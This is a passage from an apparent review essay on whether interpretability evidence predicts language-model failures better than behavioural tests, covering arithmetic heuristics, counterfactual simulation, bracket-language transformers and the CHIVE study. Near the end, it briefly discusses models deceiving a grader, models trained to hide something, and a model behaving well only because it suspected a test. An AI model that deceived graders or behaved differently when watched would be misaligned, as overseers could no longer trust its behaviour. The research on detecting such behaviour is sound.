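The two sides predict different mistakes. If a bundle of heuristics has gaps, errors should occur where few heuristics apply, and the wrong answers should have little in common with the right ones. If the heuristics overlap enough to cover the domain, errors should be near misses, in which a wrong answer fits most of the heuristics and scores slightly higher than the right one.

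Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B fails because it lacks matching rules, using 50 problems it got right and 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules matching the problems it got wrong, but together those neurons gave the right answers slightly less support. Within the range tested, the model's errors therefore did not come from a lack of rules. The difference in support was small, so it would be a weak basis for predicting which problems the model gets wrong.

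GPT-J's mistakes also look like near misses. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. A rough estimate that was too far off would cause such errors. The circles would also cause them, because numbers ten apart share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. So we can't tell from these errors which account of addition is right.

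Errors that are ten too low are evidence against the schoolbook method. A model that used this method but failed to carry would make such errors only when the units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums weren't significantly more common among these errors than among other errors.

Results on larger numbers give the other side some support. GPT-J's accuracy on sums fell from 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used numbers below 100, to 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which used numbers up to 300. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 30%. Part of the fall may come from the prompts, since Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction that improved the scores. Still, GPT-J represents numbers above 99 differently, so rules that work below 100 may not apply to them.

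Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B each got 97% of the same set of additions right. Nikankin and colleagues report similar bundles of rules in all four models, so finding a bundle would hardly help anyone work out whether a model's accuracy was 23% or 97%. They found that ablating the rules had a larger effect in Llama3-70B, and they suggest that its bundle may be more developed. How completely the rules cover the problems is more informative than whether the model uses rules.

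Othello-GPT is the clearest case of a bundle of heuristics that isn't brittle, at least within Othello. It seems to compute the board from local rules, yet it handled almost every detour in Vafa and colleagues' tests. It still occasionally ranks an illegal move first, which a simple program would never do. The researchers who found the rules proposed checking whether these mistakes come from rare positions that the rules handle badly, which would directly test the gap prediction.

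### Human arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues remark that Claude, like many people, has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. A child who adds 36 and 59 on paper with the schoolbook method also uses this table, recalling that 6+9 is 15 instead of working it out. Using stored facts and narrow rules therefore doesn't by itself rule out understanding, because otherwise hardly anyone would understand addition.

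The child also has a procedure that connects the stored facts and works for numbers of any length, which is a good reason to credit the child with more than Llama3-8B has shown in these experiments. But if psychologists discovered that adults add two-digit numbers in their heads by estimating the total and recalling the last digit, we would probably still say they understand addition, as long as they could spot an absurd answer, explain why carrying works and add longer numbers on paper.

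The experiments on arithmetic neurons didn't examine any of those abilities in the models. Nikankin and colleagues required the answer as the next token, with no written working, so they studied something closer to mental arithmetic. Claude's description of carrying the 1 suggests that it has at least learned to state the general procedure. To find out whether it also follows that procedure when it writes out a long sum column by column, researchers would have to trace the written steps.

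## Which evidence better predicts performance on unfamiliar inputs

Someone who relies on a model for addition may not care whether it uses a set of heuristics or one general procedure, as long as they can tell when it will go wrong. A few recent studies directly test whether internal evidence helps predict such failures. In these studies, researchers choose an internal signal using familiar inputs, then check how well it predicts the model's behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

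### Checking for the usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a model's answers are right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions, and used five tasks:

- Names: give the name that occurs only once in a sentence, as in the John and Mary task.
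- Prices: say whether an item's price lies between two limits.
- Cities: name the country a city is in.
- Multiple choice: answer questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.
- Harry Potter: obey an instruction to feign ignorance of the books when asked which book a passage comes from.

They then changed each task in two ways that shouldn't matter to a model with a general method, such as using a different currency sign. They deliberately picked changes that made the model less accurate. On the name task, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when they wrote the names in Chinese.

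Their best method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that if a model gets familiar questions right through a known mechanism, a new answer is probably right if it came from the same mechanism. For the city task, it works like this:

1. Start with an account of the mechanism from earlier research. Here, the model retrieves the country when it reads the city's name, and later writes it out.
2. Use distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that holds the country. This step needs only familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
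3. Give the model the new prompt, such as one with Japanese labels that asks about Lima. Note its answer and record the part of its activations found in step 2.
4. Copy that part into a run on a familiar prompt about, say, Paris. If the model answered "Peru" for Lima by the usual route, it should now answer "Peru" here too.
5. Repeat step 4 with k familiar prompts and calculate

score = familiar runs that give the expected answer / k

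If the model had answered "Japan" for Lima because the solved example in the prompt was about a Japanese city, the activations at "Lima" might still encode Peru. The familiar runs would then produce "Peru" instead of "Japan", and the low score would correctly suggest an error. But if the model had learned that Lima was in Chile, the familiar runs could all produce "Chile" and the score would be high. The method mainly checks how the model reached its answer, so it can miss a wrong fact retrieved in the usual way.

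For the name task, researchers can work out the expected answer from either the model's answer or the new sentence. Using the sentence would in effect give the method the right answer, an unfair advantage over other methods.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two common ways of predicting errors. One is a confidence score based on the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The other is a probe they trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using activations at the end of the prompt. They tested all the methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and scored them by AUC-ROC, where guessing gets 0.5. The table gives results for seven of the ten altered settings, using the best version of each score.

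| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: labels in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: solved examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: extra option that names a wrong answer as correct | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
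| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its lead on the reworded Harry Potter question is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it may be due to chance.

The city task shows most clearly that the advantage depends on how unfamiliar the input is. Huang and colleagues put two solved examples from one country in the prompt, then asked about a city in another country.

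| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With examples from Vietnam, internal evidence gave no advantage. With examples from Suriname, the model made many more mistakes and its confidence predicted them much less well, but counterfactual simulation worked as well as before. If each method's scores followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, catching 90% of the mistakes in the Suriname examples would also mean rejecting about 65% of the right answers using confidence, but only about 21% using counterfactual simulation.

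### Where the advantage shrinks

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, confidence predicted errors slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little except their format. The known mechanism covers how the model selects an option, but not how it works out the answer to a question about algebra or international law. Their poster about the study gives the example of an algebra question about the degree of a field extension. The model chose the correct answer, 4, when the options were labelled with letters, but chose 6 when the labels were Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. Checking how the model selects an option could plausibly catch this error, but would be less likely to catch one caused by not knowing the algebra.

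A signal that helps cause the answer doesn't necessarily predict errors. Variables that did better in interchange interventions, the swaps between two runs, generally predicted errors better, but this relationship disappeared among variables whose swaps worked nearly every time. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

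The study's notion of unfamiliarity is also fairly narrow. Because nobody outside Meta knows exactly what Llama's training data contains, the study defines a shift as a change to something the mechanism should ignore. Apart from the new names and cities, most of these changes affect the wording or format of the prompt. The study doesn't test whether the method predicts failures on harder versions of a task, such as addition with more digits, where a mechanism that has worked so far might no longer be adequate.

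There are also stronger comparisons than confidence scores and ordinary probes. A confidence score summarises one answer to one prompt, but a tester could also reword the question, change irrelevant details and check whether the answer stays the same. Huang and colleagues did not include such a test.

### Probes that lose their accuracy

Ordinary probes also use internal evidence, but they often did worse than confidence in Huang and colleagues' tests. The probe for right and wrong answers scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but 0.627 when the currency sign changed. On the Harry Potter task, it fell from 0.940 to 0.648 when they reworded the question. A prediction based on activations is therefore not necessarily robust.

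Orgad, Toker and colleagues also had trouble finding internal features that predict errors across different tasks and datasets, according to Huang and colleagues, who cite their 2024 paper *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. A probe trained on right and wrong answers can pick up anything that separates them in its training data. In a set of price questions, for example, it might learn that the model often fails when the price is close to a limit. If a new currency sign causes a different kind of failure, we have no reason to expect the probe to detect it.

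Some of the loss depends on where the researchers put the probe. Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the part of the activations that holds the causal variable. On the altered price questions, this raised the score from 0.627 to 0.693, still far below the 0.856 of counterfactual simulation. On the city task with examples from Suriname, it raised the score from 0.858 to 0.917, most of the way to the 0.931 of counterfactual simulation.

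### Brackets and attention

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, whose first author is not the Li who led the work on Othello-GPT, tried to predict which rule a model would follow on new data. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. At any point in a string,

depth = opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far

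A model could follow a counting rule and accept any string whose depth is 0 at the end, meaning it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Or it could follow a nesting rule, which also requires that the depth never fall below 0, so that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both gave perfect scores on familiar data. The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, as in ")(", so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

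All 270 models got at least 99% of the familiar strings right. On the new strings, some accepted nearly everything, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected most strings, as the nesting rule requires. A third group, all with a single layer, accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These models can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the invalid ones. They had apparently learned it early in training and stopped using it only for the kinds of string they were trained on.

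Li and colleagues then looked for signs of nesting in the models' attention heads, which control how much each earlier symbol contributes to the current position. They called a head hierarchical if, at the end of the string, it separated symbols with negative depth from the rest by giving one kind more attention than the other. A head had to do this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds.

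Models that had a hierarchical head on familiar data were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new data. This was true of both two-layer and three-layer models. Checking for these heads helped predict which models would follow the rule, even when the researchers already knew how they had trained each model. No single-layer model had such a head or followed the nesting rule.

Ablation supported the explanation that these heads carry out the nesting rule, but only for some of them. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models whose heads always favoured negative depth on those strings, but rose in models whose heads favoured negative or non-negative depth to match the last symbol. Both kinds of head appeared alongside the nesting rule about equally often, but the matching heads seem to have interfered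 with it. Because the researchers altered all the heads at once, they can't rule out that other heads in the same models caused the improvement.

A signal can therefore predict behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. For example, a side effect of learning to nest could still indicate that a model has learned to do so. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, used such results to argue that causal interventions aren't the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues compare their approach to twin studies in genetics, which rely on correlations across many people and can sometimes be more informative than editing a single gene.

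They also found reasons to distrust internal evidence from familiar data. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 23% were not hierarchical on the new ones. A quarter of the heads that matched the last symbol on familiar strings always favoured negative depth on the new ones. As with the neurons in BERT, a label that describes a head correctly on one dataset may be wrong on another.

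Ablation results didn't carry over well either. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average but had large effects on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that work on familiar strings but fail on new ones. If so, an ablation that does no harm on familiar data is weak evidence that the ablated part doesn't matter.

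The internal signal had little competition in this study. Every model passed the familiar test, so its score could not distinguish models that follow the counting rule from those that follow the nesting rule. But a tester could distinguish all three groups with two new strings, if each model applied its rule consistently:

| Rule | ")(" | "())(" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | accept | accept |
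| Nesting | reject | reject |
| First symbol | reject | accept |

The tester wouldn't need to know the rules. About 16% of random strings of 20 brackets have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, and any of these would separate counting from nesting. Internal evidence beat a test that was certain to be uninformative, and a small amount of more varied testing would have worked as well. The result is more useful as a demonstration that internal evidence can predict performance on unfamiliar inputs, since in a real task the inputs that separate the possible rules may be much harder to find.

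The method also depends on having many models to compare. Li and colleagues could train 270 because each was tiny, and they say the patterns may not apply to large models. Training hundreds of leading language models to learn which attention patterns go with which rule would cost too much.

### Simplified models on new structures

Researchers usually simplify a model before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most, or by clustering the activations and treating each cluster as one state. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tested whether such simplifications still match the original model on unfamiliar inputs, using transformers trained on bracket languages and on code completion. The simplified versions matched the original models well on familiar data but less well on kinds of structure held out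 from training.

Suppose a model uses one direction in its activations only for brackets nested more than ten deep, and the familiar strings are never that deep. The direction hardly varies on those strings, so a method that simplifies the model by keeping only the most variable directions will discard it. The simplified model will then match the original perfectly on the familiar strings but not on deeper ones.

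The simplified versions failed on some structures that the originals handled correctly, but sometimes they did better than the originals. Forecasts based on them could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A simplified version that generalises better than the original is especially misleading for a claim about understanding, because researchers would find in it a general method that the original doesn't fully have.

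This is a risk for any account of a circuit that researchers have checked only on familiar inputs. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids it, because researchers run the full model on each new input and check whether the mechanism they found still produces the answer.

### Reading activations or reading the transcript

The least favourable result for internal evidence comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which presents CHIVE, a system for studying unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that the function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had probably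 caused the mistake.

CHIVE finds such cases and tests possible causes automatically. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model picks out surprising behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Finally, a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, because they don't treat the explanations as established.

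They turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To leave a clear gap between true and false claims, they kept only edits that changed it by at least 50 points or by at most 15. They then asked a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether each claim was true. One version saw only the transcript and the claim. Others could also make up to five requests to one of these tools for reading Gemma's activations:

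- An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which produces a written description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features with their labels.

They repeated the test with two other companies' models making the predictions. The table gives AUC-ROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
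| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Changing the number of requests, or how much of the transcript each covered, made no clear difference for Opus. The tools didn't help with predictions about a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. The researchers had good reason to want a better result, since Karvonen and his co-authors had all helped develop the activation oracle, and three of the four had worked on the natural-language autoencoder.

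The tool outputs did influence the predictions. In one trial, Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that can't generate text. Opus found no sign in the activations that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so it correctly became more confident that reminding Gemma what chatbots do would change nothing. In another trial, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from an unrelated part of the prompt. The activation descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had generated the name without copying it.

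The main problem seems to be that the tools rarely connect a cause with its effect. Their descriptions nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit would change, but these were usually visible in the transcript too. Only 3 of 479 true claims came with a description that explicitly linked the two. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding their frequency to the prediction from the transcript raised AUC-ROC by only 0.001.

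### Limits of the CHIVE result

Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions from the test because changing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. Their result therefore applies to tools that only read activations, and isn't evidence against counterfactual simulation, which depends on intervening. They also don't establish whether better tools could extract the causal information from the activations, or whether it is missing there and would have to come from weights or circuits.

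Predicting what an edit does has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit and see. Karvonen and colleagues use the task as a checkable substitute for questions that are harder to settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. They also don't know how accurate predictions could be, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

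In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours are simple, like coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. Models might represent more sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, in a way the tools can detect more easily. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide something. In those tests, a suspicious concept was easy to notice because it often appeared in the activations but not in the prompt, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt.

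Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with its models, sometimes to say what a model knew or intended. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for this, but recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs as suggestive evidence only. They also note that most of these reports don't show what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the internal evidence added.

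The study also weakens the claim that researchers need to look inside a model to come up with good hypotheses about what to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

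Behavioural records can improve predictions too. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. It became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including on transcripts from a different source, and was nearly as accurate as Opus was when reading the transcript. In a related experiment, a Llama model trained on the same number of claims about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The training therefore seems to have taught Qwen general lessons about how it behaves, without giving it special access to its internal states.

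### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Internal signal | Rival signal | Kind of unfamiliarity | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Whether a known mechanism produced the answer | Confidence and ordinary probes | Changed wording, language, format, names or examples | Internal signal best in 8 of 10 settings |
| Li and colleagues | 270 small transformers | Attention patterns | Accuracy on familiar strings, training settings | Strings on which the possible rules disagree | Attention predicted the rule, even where it didn't implement it |
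| *Interpretability Illusions* | Transformers trained on brackets and code | Simplified version of the model | None; compared with the full model | New structures | Match got worse on new structures |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B | Readings from three activation tools | Strong language model reading the transcript | Edited versions of the prompt | No gain from internal signals |

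Internal evidence did best when researchers already knew a lot about the mechanism. For the name task, Huang and colleagues had years of work on how models pick the right name, and they knew which variable to check. For multiple-choice questions, they knew only how the model handles the options. CHIVE's behaviours come from ordinary conversations and have many different causes, so predicting them meant guessing which parts of the activations mattered.

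Intervening also seems to improve predictions, though the evidence is mixed. On the altered name and price tasks, patching the variable into other runs gave better predictions than reading it with a probe. But Li and colleagues made useful predictions just by observing attention, and some states that Huang and colleagues successfully patched were almost useless for predicting errors. An intervention is probably most useful when it checks a step that sometimes fails and whose failure usually leads to a wrong answer.

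The baselines varied in strength at least as much as the internal methods varied. Internal evidence was most clearly better when compared with a test on familiar inputs that all 270 models had passed. It usually predicted better than confidence scores and ordinary probes, but not better than a leading language model that could read the whole transcript. Such a model has learned a lot about how language models behave, so it can guess that misleading names cause coding mistakes without examining activations. In the taxi study, too, a behavioural test of whether models could tell street corners apart tracked their performance on detours better than probe accuracy did.

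The studies also predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict whether one answer is right, Li and colleagues predict which rule a model will follow, and Karvonen and colleagues predict whether an edit will change a behaviour. Because the studies differ in so many ways, we can't tell from them how much each difference matters. But a check on a known mechanism performed so differently from a general description of the activations that it suggests "internal evidence" is too broad a category to rank above or below behavioural evidence.

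### A comparison at equal cost

None of these studies compares internal evidence with a strong behavioural test that costs the same. Counterfactual simulation is expensive, because researchers have to run the model once for every familiar prompt into which they copy the new state. If they use 20 prompts, an invented figure, they need 20 extra runs to check one answer. A tester could use those 20 runs to ask the same question with different wording, names or examples, and calculate

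score = reworded versions that give the original answer / 20

This could be a much stronger baseline than the model's confidence in one answer. It would probably do badly when the model makes the same mistake in every wording of the question. Counterfactual simulation might catch some of those mistakes if they don't come from the usual mechanism, but it could miss a wrong fact that the model retrieves through that mechanism. The two methods may work best together, so the experiment should also test a score that combines them.

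A fair comparison should count the preparation each method needs. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of prompts to locate a variable, which takes at least 20,000 runs of the model. With as many runs, a tester could ask 1,000 other questions in 20 ways each and learn which kinds of disagreement among the answers go with errors. The comparison should also count researchers' time. Huang and colleagues relied on mechanisms already known from earlier studies, but someone studying a new task would have to find the mechanism first.

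The unfamiliar inputs should include harder cases, such as sums with more digits or stories with more characters, as well as changes that the model should ignore. Separate teams should write them, as with fresh test sets, and keep them hidden until both sides have submitted their predictions. If testers could sample freely from the new inputs, they could measure accuracy directly, and 738 questions would be enough to get within five percentage points. The comparison is useful when they can't do this, either because nobody knows what the new inputs will look like or because checking the answers is too expensive.

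If the reworded questions predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did, the simulation's advantage in the existing results would largely be due to weak comparison methods. If counterfactual simulation still did better, or the combined score clearly beat the reworded questions alone, researchers would have good evidence that they can learn something about unfamiliar inputs by looking inside a model that they could not have learned as easily from its behaviour.
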